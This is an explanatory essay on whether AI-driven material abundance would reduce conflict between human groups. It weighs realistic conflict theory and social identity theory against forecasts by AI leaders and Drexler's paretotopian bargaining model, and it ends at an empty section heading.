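# Would AI-driven material abundance reduce conflict between human groups?

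## What abundance and conflict mean in this question

Advanced AI could make most goods and services far cheaper. Machines that could do most kinds of work, including building more machines, would remove one of the main limits on what an economy can produce, the supply of human labour. Some leaders of AI companies and some theorists predict that nations, classes and ethnic groups would then have much less to fight over. This prediction depends heavily on whether groups come into conflict because they want the same scarce things, which social scientists have debated for more than a century.

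Some practical choices depend on whether plenty brings peace by itself. If it does, a government can expect quarrels between groups to shrink as its economy grows, and has a reason to speed that growth. If it does not, the government will need treaties, courts and ways of sharing power however rich its citizens become, and a race between countries to reach abundance first could set off the fighting that people hoped to escape.

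### Three claims about plenty

Material abundance is a state in which most goods and services cost so little that people can satisfy their ordinary wants for them. Talk of abundance tends to run together three claims:

- Goods become cheap.
- Everyone receives them.
- Nothing that anyone wants is scarce.

Material abundance requires goods to be cheap and widely distributed, but it can exist alongside some kinds of scarcity. Making goods cheap does not by itself guarantee that they will be widely distributed or that all scarcity will end.

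Low prices help only people who have money and can get to the goods. Suppose that automated farms and factories cut the cost of feeding, clothing and housing a person to one dollar a day. Someone who lost a job to those machines, owns no share in them and gets no public payment still could not pay it. A government could also starve a rebellious province by blockading it, even if the next province had surplus grain.

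Other things that people want cannot be manufactured. A country has only one head of government at a time, and a hilltop that two religions hold sacred cannot be duplicated. Contests over such things are often zero-sum, which means that one side gains exactly what the other loses. Contests over ordinary goods can also be zero-sum, depending on what people want from them. Suppose two groups hold amounts *a* and *b* of some good. If each cares only about its own amount, growth can please both, as when 60 and 40 become 600 and 400. But if each cares only about its lead over the other, the first group's payoff is *a* − *b* and the second's is *b* − *a*. These payoffs always add up to zero, so no increase in production can make both groups better off. In the example, tenfold growth widens the first group's lead from 20 to 200. People presumably care about both their own amount and their lead,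 in a mixture that varies with the good and the rival.

### Bias, hostility and violence

"Conflict", like "abundance", is a loose word, and it can cover bias, hostility and violence between groups. Intergroup bias means treating or rating one's own group better than another, with or without ill will, as when a football supporter gives a spare ticket to a fellow supporter rather than to an equally keen stranger. Intergroup hostility means disliking another group or wishing it harm, as when a supporter is delighted to hear that a rival club is going bankrupt. Intergroup violence means an organised physical attack by one group on another, as when forty supporters arrange to meet at a railway station and attack the rival's supporters as they leave the train. It ranges from riots to war.

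Giving away the ticket requires only a preference, while gloating requires ill will. The attack requires planning, people willing to risk injury or arrest, and usually a leader. A finding about one of these outcomes therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the others, though writers on the subject often assume it does. Böhm, Rusch and Baron (2020) list prejudice, discrimination and engagement in conflict as separate outcomes that theories in the field try to predict, and call for a more refined vocabulary in *The psychology of intergroup conflict*.

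There is evidence that a group can be biased in its own favor without being hostile to outsiders. In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, the social psychologist Brewer (1999) describes a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she conducted with Donald Campbell. Almost all the groups rated themselves above every other group on traits such as honesty and friendliness. Yet the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. With only 30 groups, that result is compatible with a true correlation of about a third in either direction, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong one.

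Hostility and violence can also occur without each other. Brewer notes that groups have despised each other for long periods without going to war, because people tend to avoid what they despise. People can take part in violence without much hatred. *Motivation and Intergroup Aggression*, by Sherif and Sherif, cites a survey of American soldiers in the Second World War. Most gave their reason as finishing the task or loyalty to the men in their unit, and only 2 percent named anger, revenge or fighting spirit. Soldiers may understate their hatred to a researcher, though, and the leaders who start a war may feel a great deal of it.

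The same essay discusses a comparison by the psychologist Otto Klineberg, who observed in 1950 that white Brazilians were on the whole much poorer than white Americans, but that Brazil had no lynchings of its Black citizens. Sherif and Sherif attributed the difference to whether society tolerated lynching. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it shows why a measure of hardship, or even of resentment, does not reliably predict whether people will kill.

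A decline in war as AI made goods abundant would therefore not prove that groups had stopped disliking one another. An experiment on how people share a few coins also could not settle whether rich countries will fight.

### Realistic conflict theory

Among academic theories, the forecast is closest to realistic conflict theory, which holds that hostility between groups comes from incompatible goals, above all competition for things only one side can have. The theory is called "realistic" because the groups want something that exists apart from their quarrel, such as land or jobs. Its founders contrasted it with explanations that traced hostility to aggressive instincts or childhood frustrations.

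*Folkways* (1906), by the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, contains an early version of the idea that scarcity causes conflict between groups. In Brewer's account, Sumner thought that people first banded together because they had to compete with others for scarce natural resources, and that this competition produced both loyalty inside the group and hatred of outsiders. "The exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside", he wrote. On this view, if scarcity ended, both the hatred and the loyalty should fade.

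Donald Campbell, the psychologist who later worked with Brewer in East Africa, named the theory in 1965. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, quote his central hypothesis: "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". The fuller version belongs to Muzafer Sherif, who built it on summer camp studies of boys between 1949 and 1954 and developed it in his 1966 book *In Common Predicament*. Sherif, in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, draws conclusions that come to four propositions:

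1. When one group can reach its goal only at the other's expense, members of each group come to dislike and stereotype the other.
2. The same competition makes each group more united.
3. Contact between hostile groups, even in pleasant surroundings, does not by itself reduce the hostility.
4. A series of superordinate goals, which both groups want and can reach only together, does reduce it.

Sherif defined a group as people with settled roles towards one another and norms of their own, so strangers who merely share a label would not count. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) list direct economic gain among the factors that other theorists had wrongly treated as the sole or primary cause of relations between groups. They accept that it can weigh heavily when it becomes a goal that the whole group shares.

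These propositions do not logically imply the forecast about AI. Sherif and Sherif describe a conflict of goals as "the sufficient condition" for aggressive tendencies towards another group, meaning that hostility follows where goals clash. The forecast depends on a different claim, that hostility does not arise where goals do not clash. The first claim can be true and the second false. Rain is enough to wet a street, for example, but a burst pipe can wet it too. Some accounts of the theory assert both claims. The textbook chapter *Realistic Group Conflict Theory* gives the example of two groups foraging for food, and infers that there will be no conflict if there is enough for both. Experiments showing that hostility grows when competition is added cannot establish this much bolder claim, which requires evidence from cases where competition is absent.

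### Real and perceived competition

Campbell wrote of *real* conflicts of interest, but other versions of the theory don't require the conflict to be real. Sherif and colleagues hold that prejudice develops whenever a group perceives another "as frustrating or as an obstacle", and Brewer writes that a threat can have its effect whether it is actual or imagined.

A well-known application of realistic conflict theory concerns busing, the American policy of transporting pupils to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. McKenzie and Twose's *Applications and Extensions of Realistic Conflict Theory* describes a 1983 study in which Lawrence Bobo found that perceived threat predicted white opposition to busing far better than anything else he examined, while a general dislike of Black people was not a significant predictor. Other researchers interpret the data differently.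 If Bobo was right, these white Americans opposed busing because they believed Black Americans could compete with them for scarce resources or challenge norms they valued, and people can believe this whether or not resources are actually scarce.

Abundance increases supply, but a country could double every household's income while many of its citizens still believed that immigrants were taking what was theirs. According to Sherif and colleagues, stereotypes that arise from a conflict often outlast it because they become part of the group's shared ideas and are passed on through its language. Sherif adds that children pick up such prejudices without any bad experience of the people concerned, and that a group's ranking of outsiders can persist for generations. So even if scarcity created a particular hatred, ending scarcity might not end the hatred, or not soon. Sherif's remedy was for groups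 to work together towards goals that neither could reach alone. There could be fewer such goals if machines supplied each group separately with whatever it needed.

### When status counts as a resource

Sumner had natural resources in mind. By 1979 the theory covered more than these, and Tajfel and Turner summarise it as a claim about "scarce resources, such as power, prestige, or wealth". McKenzie and Twose list group security, military might and social status alongside economic considerations. They also cite Scott Cummings's 1980 sociological work on how unequal shares can divide groups even when the resource is abundant.

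The longer list changes what the theory implies about AI. If the contested resources are only food, land and consumer goods, a technology that multiplies most of these should remove much of the cause of hostility, although land would remain a problem. But it should not if status is also one of the resources. Status, as Tajfel and Turner define it, is a ranking of perceived prestige, so one group can rise only if another falls, however rich they both are. Material abundance would leave this competition in place, and people with no worries about food or rent might have more time and money to spend on it. A supporter of the forecast who appeals to realistic conflict theory therefore has to defend the narrow version, in which groups compete only for material resources, and its leading proponents did not hold that version. Sherif and Sherif even remark that the most violent human aggression seems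 to involve groups with *more* food and space, though they offer this as an impression, without figures.

Unequal status does not always produce hostility, although the broad theory, which counts status as a resource, implies that groups at the bottom of a hierarchy should resent those at the top. Tajfel and Turner review decades of research in which groups such as Black Americans, French Canadians and New Zealand Maori frequently thought poorly of their own group and well of the dominant one. Then, within a decade or so, members of these groups began to reject this low opinion of themselves and to press political and economic claims with a new militancy. They were often less deprived by then than they had been before, so worsening hardship cannot account for the change. Tajfel and Turner attribute it to a search for a positive group identity. Pressing a just claim is very different from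 violence, and some of these conflicts were well worth having. Still, the change is hard to reconcile with the view that groups quarrel less as their material condition improves.

This breadth also makes the theory hard to disprove. If any prize can count as a resource, and an imagined threat works as well as a real one, a defender can explain every case of hostility after the fact by finding something the two sides believed they were competing for. To test the theory, researchers have to say beforehand what the groups are competing over and measure the perceived threat separately from the hostility it is supposed to cause.

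People who expect abundance to bring peace think that groups fight mainly over the kinds of goods AI could multiply, so hostility would fade once those goods were no longer scarce. Social identity theorists doubt that hostility requires incompatible goals. They think people draw self-esteem from their groups and so want them to compare well with others, which means the division into "us" and "them" may be enough to start a rivalry. Other critics accept that incompatible goals cause hostility but expect many of those goals to survive, because rank, power and safety from one's neighbours would stay scarce. Anyone in these camps can also doubt that the new wealth would reach everyone, which depends more on ownership and politics than on group psychology.

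## The case that abundance would bring peace

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects AI-driven abundance to reduce conflict. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that in a world of limited resources "things ultimately become zero-sum", and that scarcity is "not the only source, but it's a major source of conflict". He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, to lift these limits if people build it responsibly, creating what he calls "radical abundance".

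### From cheap energy to peace

Hassabis's example starts with AI helping scientists to master nuclear fusion, or to find much better batteries or superconductors. Energy would then cost almost nothing. Water shortages would end, because a desalination plant needs only energy and seawater. Splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen would provide cheap rocket fuel, which would make asteroid mining practical, though he thought the infrastructure would take decades to build.

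Water disputes show how abundance could reduce conflict. A country downstream of a neighbour's dam has a strong reason to threaten that neighbour if its farms would otherwise die, but much less reason if a desalination plant on its own coast can supply as much water for next to nothing. A landlocked country would still need a pipeline across another country's territory, so it would still depend on a neighbour.

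Perrigo objected that land is finite and that someone could amass the wealth from those asteroids. Hassabis replied that he meant a world that was no longer zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective". He said that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that. He admitted that he had not spent much time on how the wealth would be shared.

His forecast is therefore fairly modest. In it, abundance removes one cause of conflict but leaves others, and he does not say how large a share of conflict he means by "major". If disputes over resources caused half of all wars, ending those disputes might halve the number of wars, but the effect would be smaller if the same rivals found something else to fight about.

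Hassabis also moves rather quickly from "finite" to "zero-sum". A finite supply makes one side's gain the other's loss only when their combined wants exceed it. The air at sea level is finite, but nobody fights over breathing it. His argument can therefore hold even though asteroids are finite too, as long as people's wants stay below the new limits.

Versions of this argument predate the current excitement about AI. In *Living in a zero-sum world economy*, the economics columnist Wolf (2007) wrote that for about two centuries people have lived in a "positive-sum" economy, in which everybody can become better off. He believed this was why democracy had become a political norm and empires had largely vanished. A country that can grow rich through its own industry has less need for its neighbour's land. Wolf asked how long such a world could last, given the pressures of climate change and energy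 supply. Hassabis expects AI to lift these limits, among others. But both world wars took place during those two centuries, and several of the richest countries of the time fought each other in them, so a growing economy does not guarantee peace.

### Generosity after a windfall

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines a world in which AI has solved most practical problems, suggests that abundance could make people more generous. In Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia*, he says that people generally find generosity easier when their lives are going well and they have just had "a big windfall". He says that everything gets tougher when there is not enough for everybody and the question is who will starve, but that AI could provide "an enormously big pie".

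Hassabis's argument concerns what groups stand to gain by fighting, while Bostrom's concerns how willing they are to share, so Bostrom's could apply even where one group was strong enough to take what it wanted. His argument is most convincing for people who move from hunger to security. Many families in rich countries made that move generations ago, and a further windfall might change them less. Generosity also depends on the relationship between giver and recipient. A lottery winner may buy his sister a house but give nothing to a neighbour who is suing him.

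The Big Think article makes a stronger claim than Bostrom does in the passages it quotes. It opens with Sherif's 1954 summer camp study and credits him with concluding that scarcity is one of the main drivers of all human conflict. Sherif himself attributed conflict to incompatible goals of any kind, not just scarcity.

### Other leaders on abundance and war

Some of the best-known forecasts of abundance concern living standards. After an AI summit at the White House in September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome of advanced AI. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that Musk predicted a universal high income and better health care. People could have both even if their country were at war.

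Musk has also predicted that money will cease to matter. The investor Vinod Khosla answered that this would be true in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). If Khosla is right, a country with bitterly divided politics might never get the abundance that was supposed to ease those divisions.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, warned in a September 2024 essay that without enough infrastructure, AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) treats the line as an admission that the new age might have distribution problems. Altman's remedy, in a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, was to make computing power cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips. He shares Hassabis's premise that people fight over what is scarce,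 and he applies it to AI itself. On that premise, the years before computing power becomes plentiful could be dangerous.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more guarded. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expected AI to make the economic pie "gigantic", but he was much less confident that it would improve government than that it would advance biology and relieve poverty. He based his hope for cooperation more on values than on wealth, because he thought people's intuitions about fairness and cooperation build on one another over time in a way that their destructive impulses often do not. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls having suggested that AI could contribute to "global peace", but calls it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power humanity is about to receive.

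### Drexler's model

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has put the hope that abundance would bring peace into mathematical form. He presented the argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and an essay of the same name sets out the model. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

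The model begins with two actors, A and B, who divide a fixed quantity of resources, set to 1, so whatever A gains, B loses.

Drexler then assumes that each actor values its holdings by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This reflects the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. A and B are still in conflict, because with a fixed total A can gain only at B's expense.

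Next, the total grows by 50 percent, from 1 to 1.5. An even split now gives each actor 0.75, up from 0.5. But a greedy actor could still gain much more by taking a larger share. If A takes 90 percent, it gets 1.35 and leaves B with 0.15, far less than B had at the start.

If the total grows 1000-fold, an even split gives each actor 500. If A takes 90 percent instead, B still receives 100, which is 200 times what it had before. Measured in logarithms, A gains ln 1000, or about 6.9, by going from 0.5 to 500, and ln 1800, or about 7.5, by going from 0.5 to 900. An even split therefore gives A 92 percent of the benefit it would get from taking nine-tenths. If the total grew by only 50 percent, the figure would be 41 percent.

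Finally, Drexler argues that an actor that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance, and may lose or set off a war that destroys much more than the extra share was worth. He concludes that the attempt is not worth the risk and that each actor does best to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair. He said in the talk that "if you fight over stuff, you probably lose", and that the winner does not get much either. He thought that fighting over resources in the South China Sea, where several countries have competing claims, would come to look absurd.

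### A gamble for 90 percent

Drexler infers that the extra share is not worth fighting for because it is a small part of the total gain. This inference is doubtful, because a choice depends on the difference between the options, and growth that arrives whichever option an actor picks does not change that difference. Under logarithmic utility, having 900 instead of 500 is better by ln 1.8, or about 0.59, which is also the benefit of having 0.9 instead of 0.5.

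A simple gamble shows what follows. Two sides hold half each. One of them can accept its half, or it can fight for 90 percent and keep only 10 percent if it loses. Let *p* be its chance of winning. With a pie of size 1, fighting is exactly as good as peace when

*p* ln 0.9 + (1 − *p*) ln 0.1 = ln 0.5

This gives *p* = ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73 percent. A side with a better chance of winning than that should fight. Making the pie 1000 times larger adds ln 1000 to the value of every outcome, which cancels out, so the threshold is still 73 percent and growth does not make peace more likely in this version.

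Suppose instead that losing forfeits the growth, so that the loser ends up with half of the *old* pie. Each side then chooses between a certain 500 and a war that leaves it with 900 if it wins and 0.5 if it loses. To justify fighting, it needs a winning chance of at least ln 1000 / ln 1800, or about 92 percent. Even a side that was sure to defeat its rival should not fight if it saw more than about an 8 percent chance that the war would destroy the growth and leave it where it began. In this case, Drexler is right that a bigger pie favours peace.

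The answer also depends on the assumed cost of fighting. The table shows the chance of winning a side would need for fighting to be worthwhile. In the first three rows, the loser gets 10 percent of the larger pie before any listed costs are subtracted.

| What fighting costs | Pie grows by 50% | Pie grows 1000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 73% | 73% |
| A fifth of whatever each side ends up with | 83% | 83% |
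| A fixed amount of goods, equal to 5% of the old pie | 79% | 73% |
| The growth, if the side loses | 41% | 92% |
| Nearly everything, if the side loses (it keeps 1% of the old pie) | 88% | 95% |

The row with a fixed cost weakens the optimists' case. If an invasion takes a set quantity of steel, fuel and machines, an economy 1000 times larger can easily pay for it, so abundance makes war slightly more tempting. The bottom row is closer to the position of two nuclear powers. They already have a strong reason for restraint, since the required chance would be 87 percent even with no growth, and abundance strengthens that reason only a little.

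Much depends on whether war would endanger the growth. It could if the growth relied on a few chip factories or on trade between the rivals. But if machines could rebuild whatever a war destroyed, the loser might suffer only a delay. A winner that captured the machines intact might lose nothing. Most of the knowledge behind the expansion would also survive a war fought after it.

Drexler's conclusion also holds if people have no use for more beyond some point, which Drexler's essay lists among the forces for cooperation. If neither side wants more than 50 times the old pie, then after a 1000-fold expansion even a 10 percent share, equal to 100 old pies, is more than enough. Neither side then gains anything by winning, so even the slightest loss from fighting is enough to deter both. Drexler adds that more of what people value will be information, such as a drug formula, which one country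 can use without leaving less for another.

Gradual satiation favours peace by making victory worth less as the pie grows. Suppose a side's utility is −1/*Q*, where *Q* is the amount it holds, so utility levels off towards a ceiling as *Q* grows. The required chance of winning is then 90 percent, again whatever the size of the pie. But in a pie 1000 times larger, moving from half to 90 percent is worth a thousandth as much. A loss that stays the same, such as grief for dead soldiers, would come to outweigh that gain. Under logarithmic utility, the gain keeps its value as the pie grows, so that loss matters no more than before.

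### Judging from the starting position

In a footnote, Drexler grants that logarithmic utility assigns the same value to a doubling at any level of wealth, but replies that real people do not. He says that most people with $100,000 a year to spend would be far more motivated by the prospect of getting $200,000 instead of $100,000 than by the prospect of getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on where someone views it from. Leaders who looked ahead from today's world to a 1000-fold expansion would therefore see little difference between 500 and 900.

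The example is persuasive, although it appeals to intuition and Drexler cites no experiment. Its implications for peace depend on why people care less about the second doubling. If $100 million already buys everything they want, their indifference would continue after the money arrived. But if $100 million merely looks enormous to someone who has $100,000, the indifference could wear off as people got used to being rich, and a government with 500 might come to want 900 as keenly as a government with 0.5 now wants 0.9. A settlement made before the expansion would then have to last after both sides had stopped thinking of their wealth as a windfall.

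Drexler's reply also holds only if leaders face the whole expansion as a single decision. He puts the world economy's usual growth at about 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate it would take 200 years to grow 1000-fold. Even at 50 percent a year, it would take 17 years. A government that planned only one year ahead would therefore face the prospect of 50 percent growth 17 times in a row, and Drexler agrees that the temptation to grab would remain strong each time.

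Leaders also have to believe in the expansion before it can affect what they do. In 2018 Drexler thought that governments would not seriously discuss growth on this scale. He wanted researchers and unofficial diplomats to prepare draft agreements anyway, so that better policies would be ready when events discredited the old ones.

Talk of abundance has since become much more respectable. In July 2026, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that resources might cease to be "the limiting factor for human progress", but he also described the field as in an intense "commercial and geopolitical race". This is only weak evidence against Drexler, since a race to build AI is not a war and few governments may yet believe in 1000-fold growth. But a leader who does believe in such growth could easily take it as a reason to achieve it first.

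### Status, power and security

Drexler acknowledges that people compete for more than resources. They also compete for positional goods, whose value depends on having more than others or ranking above them. He thinks growth can ease this rivalry to some degree, because the rich could keep their lead while everyone lived well. In the talk's example, billionaires build starships while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". He is less hopeful about the desire for power over other people, which he says "remains problematic".

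Drexler also has to explain why the poorer side would feel safe. A side with 900 could spend nine times as much on weapons as a side with 100, so the poorer side might live in luxury and still fear for its independence. In his essay, Drexler answers that unequal actors can reach a stable balance in which defence is strong enough that one side's wealth need not threaten the other. In the talk, he suggests building systems that are truly defensive, so that neither side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. He calls this question central to whether the good outcome is possible but treats a deeper discussion as beyond the essay's scope, so his case for peace depends on a claim about military technology that he does not defend there.

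Old conflicts might also continue after their original cause had gone. Drexler traces war back to tribes competing for what land could provide, but he accepts that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes of conflict that are largely independent of that competition. Even if the competition for resources vanished, he writes, its effects "would persist indefinitely".

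## The case that group identity is enough for hostility

Drexler worried that hatreds born of scarcity would outlive it. A further difficulty, according to social identity theory, is that groups may become rivals without ever having competed for anything material, because people want their own group to compare well with others. Tajfel and Turner, psychologists at the University of Bristol, set out the theory in a 1979 chapter. In *The social identity approach*, Brown (2019) describes the approach that grew from it as one of the most widely used in social psychology.

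### What realistic conflict theory left out

Tajfel and Turner thought that people's attachment to their own group could cause competition between groups as well as result from it. They agreed that incompatible interests make groups hostile, and thought the evidence for this was strong, but objected that realistic conflict theory treated attachment to the group as little more than a by-product of conflict. They were responding partly to experiments, some of them Tajfel's own, in which people favoured strangers who shared a trivial label with them, even though the groups had no conflicting interests.

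They meant to supplement the older theory, and denied that psychological causes of conflict mattered more than economic, political or historical ones.

Tajfel and Turner placed social behaviour on a scale. Near one end, spouses or old friends deal with each other almost entirely as individuals. Near the other, soldiers in battle respond only to which army the other person belongs to. The closer people are to the second end, the more alike members of a group behave towards outsiders, and the more they treat those outsiders as interchangeable. A clash of interests pushes people in that direction, but Tajfel and Turner argued that people can move that way without one.

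### From self-esteem to rivalry

The argument rests on three assumptions: people want to think well of themselves, their opinion of themselves depends partly on the reputation of the groups they belong to, and a group's reputation depends on how it compares with particular other groups. A town, for example, becomes known for its good schools only if the schools elsewhere are worse. If these assumptions are true, people will want their own group to come out ahead of a relevant rival, and will try to leave the group or raise its standing if it doesn't.

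None of these assumptions involves food, land or money. Tajfel and Turner therefore distinguish "realistic" competition, in which groups want something for its own sake, from "social" competition, in which they want to come out ahead. They give the example of workers who don't necessarily want higher pay but act to stop other workers' pay from catching up. They concede that the example is imperfect, because a lead in pay usually brings other advantages too.

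The two kinds of competition should affect the losers differently. A group that loses a realistic contest will probably resent the winner, because it has lost something it wanted. Losers of a contest for prestige may accept the result if they think the rules were fair, and in some experiments they even raised their opinion of the winners. Rivalry over prestige alone might therefore be milder than rivalry over a water supply.

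The theory predicts that two groups will compete only if their members identify with them, the groups differ in some way that both care about, and each sees the other as worth comparing itself with. For example, language was an especially important dividing line in Belgium, Wales and French Canada. Similar groups should generally see each other as more relevant comparisons, so they should try harder to distinguish themselves.

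Turner tested some of this on 144 male undergraduates. Groups of three discussed an issue, supposedly so that he could assess their verbal intelligence, and then rated their own work and another group's. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence important for them, favoured their own group more than science students did. The results on similarity were mixed. Arts and science groups were more biased against groups from their own field than against groups from the other, but only when Turner told them that arts students definitely had higher verbal intelligence, not when he left the ranking open.

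### What members of a low-ranked group can do

People whose group compares badly with others can leave it. Someone from a looked-down-on region might lose the accent, enter a profession and stop mentioning home. Leaving helps that person but doesn't raise the group's rank, and it makes the remaining members harder to organise. *I Want, Therefore I Am* (2017) reports that people who expect to move up become less concerned about their original group even before they leave it.

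Another response is to change the terms of comparison, which Tajfel and Turner call social creativity. They describe a 1966 study in which children built huts, and groups given poorer materials turned to making things around the hut instead. A group can also keep the old measure but reverse its value, as in the slogan "Black is beautiful", or compare itself with a different group, sometimes to that group's harm. Poverty may be easier to bear for people who compare themselves with somebody even poorer, and Tajfel and Turner think this helps to explain racism among poor whites.

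Finally, members can compete directly and try to overturn the ranking. They more often want equality than superiority, according to *Social Dominance Orientation Boosts Collective Action Among Low-Status Groups* (2021), but some want to end up on top. One of the paper's examples is the competition between the United States and China for economic or technological dominance.

People's response depends on what they believe about the ranking. If they think individuals can move up, many will try to. Otherwise, their response depends on whether they can imagine a different ranking and whether they think the current one is fair. A football club that finishes second in its league, for example, does not accept that it is permanently inferior, because it can compete again next season.

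| How members see their position | What the theory leads one to expect |
|---|---|
| Individuals can move into a higher group | Many try to leave |
| They cannot leave, and the ranking looks fixed and fair | They accept it, or find other comparisons |
| They cannot leave, and the ranking looks changeable and unfair | They compete directly |

A ranking that looks unfair but fixed, or fair but changeable, falls between the last two rows. The competition can be peaceful. *Mobilizing IDEAS in the Scottish Referendum* (2019) applies the theory to Scotland's independence referendum, where people settled a contest over a nation's standing by voting.

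High-ranked groups respond to the same conditions. *Expected Hierarchical Integration Reduces Perceptions of a Low Status Group* (2017) reviews evidence that groups whose position is safe can be gracious towards a lower group, and may even rate it above themselves on qualities that do not threaten their rank, such as warmth. Groups whose position is threatened can turn hostile. Tajfel and Turner note that after the American Civil War, white Southerners rapidly replaced their patronising stereotype of Black people as childlike with openly hostile ones.

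### The forecast for an abundant world

Tajfel and Turner's chapter does not discuss abundance, but its argument implies fairly directly that people with plenty should still want their group to compare well with others, because that wish is not for any particular quantity of goods. Suppose AI let every household in two neighbouring regions afford the same house, car and medical care. People who wanted to feel that their region was special would have to look to other differences, perhaps in language, religion, ancestry or sport, and they might emphasise those differences more than before. A narrower gap in living standards could also make the regions more similar, and so make their residents keener to distinguish themselves, although Turner's results only partly support this.

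Abundance could also make it harder for people to leave a low-ranked group. For many, a career is the main way out, and that route would narrow if machines did most jobs. People who could no longer rise on their own would have more reason to try to raise the whole group. Tajfel and Turner cite the millions of unemployed in the 1930s as people who could not escape their position individually. Those people were also poor, but the prediction depends on their being unable to rise individually, which could be equally true of someone living comfortably on a public payment.

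A technology that upset the order of professions, regions and countries would make many rankings look changeable at once. On this theory, that would likely provoke rivalry, both from groups that saw a chance to rise and from groups that feared falling.

Social identity theory would also predict little open conflict under abundance if the owners of AI held a lead so large that nobody could imagine it changing, and if most people thought the owners deserved it. Tajfel and Turner observe that past arrangements of this kind have damaged the self-esteem of the people at the bottom. Such a society would fit the forecast that abundance reduces conflict, but it would hardly be a success to be proud of.

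### Do people want conflict for its own sake?

Some people in the debate about AI make a stronger claim, that people would create conflict even if nothing forced them to. In *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment*, published on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, David Manheim and a co-author argued that disagreement gives life some of its meaning, and that institutions should contain it rather than try to abolish it. They objected to "paretotopian" plans, such as Drexler's, for assuming that a big enough gain makes old disagreements unimportant, and therefore that those disagreements were never valuable in themselves.

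In the discussion underneath, a reader suggested that AI would probably make abundance easier to achieve, and that abundance makes openness and sharing more sensible. One of the two authors replied that there would be just as much conflict, because "humans want scarcity, and they want conflict", and that people would treat different resources as important. As evidence, the author pointed out that people now regard internet access and laundry machines as minimum requirements, though both were once impossible luxuries.

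This evidence shows only that wants grow, which could keep some goods scarce if wants grew faster than supply. But a family that comes to see a washing machine as a necessity wants clean clothes, and doesn't need its neighbours to keep scrubbing theirs by hand. Showing that people want conflict itself would require cases in which they refuse a settlement that gives them everything else they wanted. Social identity theory does not imply that they would. Under that theory, people compete with other groups to feel good about their own, and those who can do so without a fight have no reason to start one. Manheim also wrote in the discussion that he did not think conflict itself was good. He worried about solutions that bypass the people who ought to be working out their own disputes.

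The American philosopher William James (1910) made a more careful case in *The Moral Equivalent of War*. He thought that military feelings were too deeply rooted to disappear until something replaced them that was better than the "glory and shame" nations get from politics and trade. He imagined asking Americans, north and south, whether they would vote to erase the Civil War from history and have a peaceful transition instead, and he plainly expected most to refuse.

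If James was right, a richer economy would not satisfy these feelings, since commerce was one of the substitutes for war he found too weak. But people can treasure the memory of a war without wanting another one. And if a substitute could work, then people want the glory rather than war itself, and they might get it from something less deadly.

### Harmless comparisons and divided loyalties

The most promising reply to the pessimistic forecast is that two groups can both compare well if they use different measures. A lead over a rival is zero-sum only when both sides measure it in the same way. Suppose one town is ahead in music by *m* points and its neighbour is ahead in football by *f* points. The first town gives music a weight of *v* out of 1 in its comparisons and football the rest, while the second gives music a weight of *w*. Adding up how far ahead each town feels gives

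(*v* − *w*)(*m* + *f*)

If both towns give music the same weight, their feelings of superiority add up to zero, and one town's pride equals the other's embarrassment. But suppose the musical town leads by 10 points in music and the football town leads by 10 in football. If the musical town gives music a weight of 0.8 and football 0.2, and the football town does the reverse, each feels 6 points ahead. People do seem to judge in this self-serving way. Tajfel and Turner cite a 1968 finding that even when groups agree about which of them has a trait, the group that has it tends to value it more highly.

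Abundance could help by giving people time and money for more pursuits, and so more ways to excel. But groups usually want outsiders to recognise their achievements. A group that did well on the old measure of worth can see a new one as an attack, and Tajfel and Turner expected tension to rise when that happened.

People also belong to several groups at once. A woman from a poor ethnic minority may be a respected surgeon, and *I Want, Therefore I Am* argues that such mixed positions are more common in modern societies than in traditional ones, where a person's ranks tended to match. If her ethnic group compares badly with others, she can still take pride in her profession, which she shares with people from other ethnic groups. This protection is weaker where wealth, religion and language all divide people along the same lines. It could also weaken if AI ended many careers, because a shared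 occupation is one of the ties between ethnic groups.

Some psychologists doubt that self-esteem is the main motive. They think people favour their own group because they expect its members to return the favour. This explanation offers more hope for peace, since people who needed fewer favours might have less reason to favour their own side. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, conclude that the two motives are linked, because putting people into groups makes them feel dependent on one another, and dependence makes them feel like a group.

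Even if self-esteem is the motive, it need not lead to hostility or violence. Tajfel and Turner saw no reason to think that a group's efforts to distinguish itself must cause conflict, and they treated a low opinion of another group as different from hostility towards it. They suggested that hostility would follow when one group blocked another's efforts to distinguish itself, but nobody had yet tested this. For example, a linguistic minority might be content with its own schools, songs and newspapers for generations, and turn against the majority only when the government banned its language.

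## The case that rivalry moves to status, power and security

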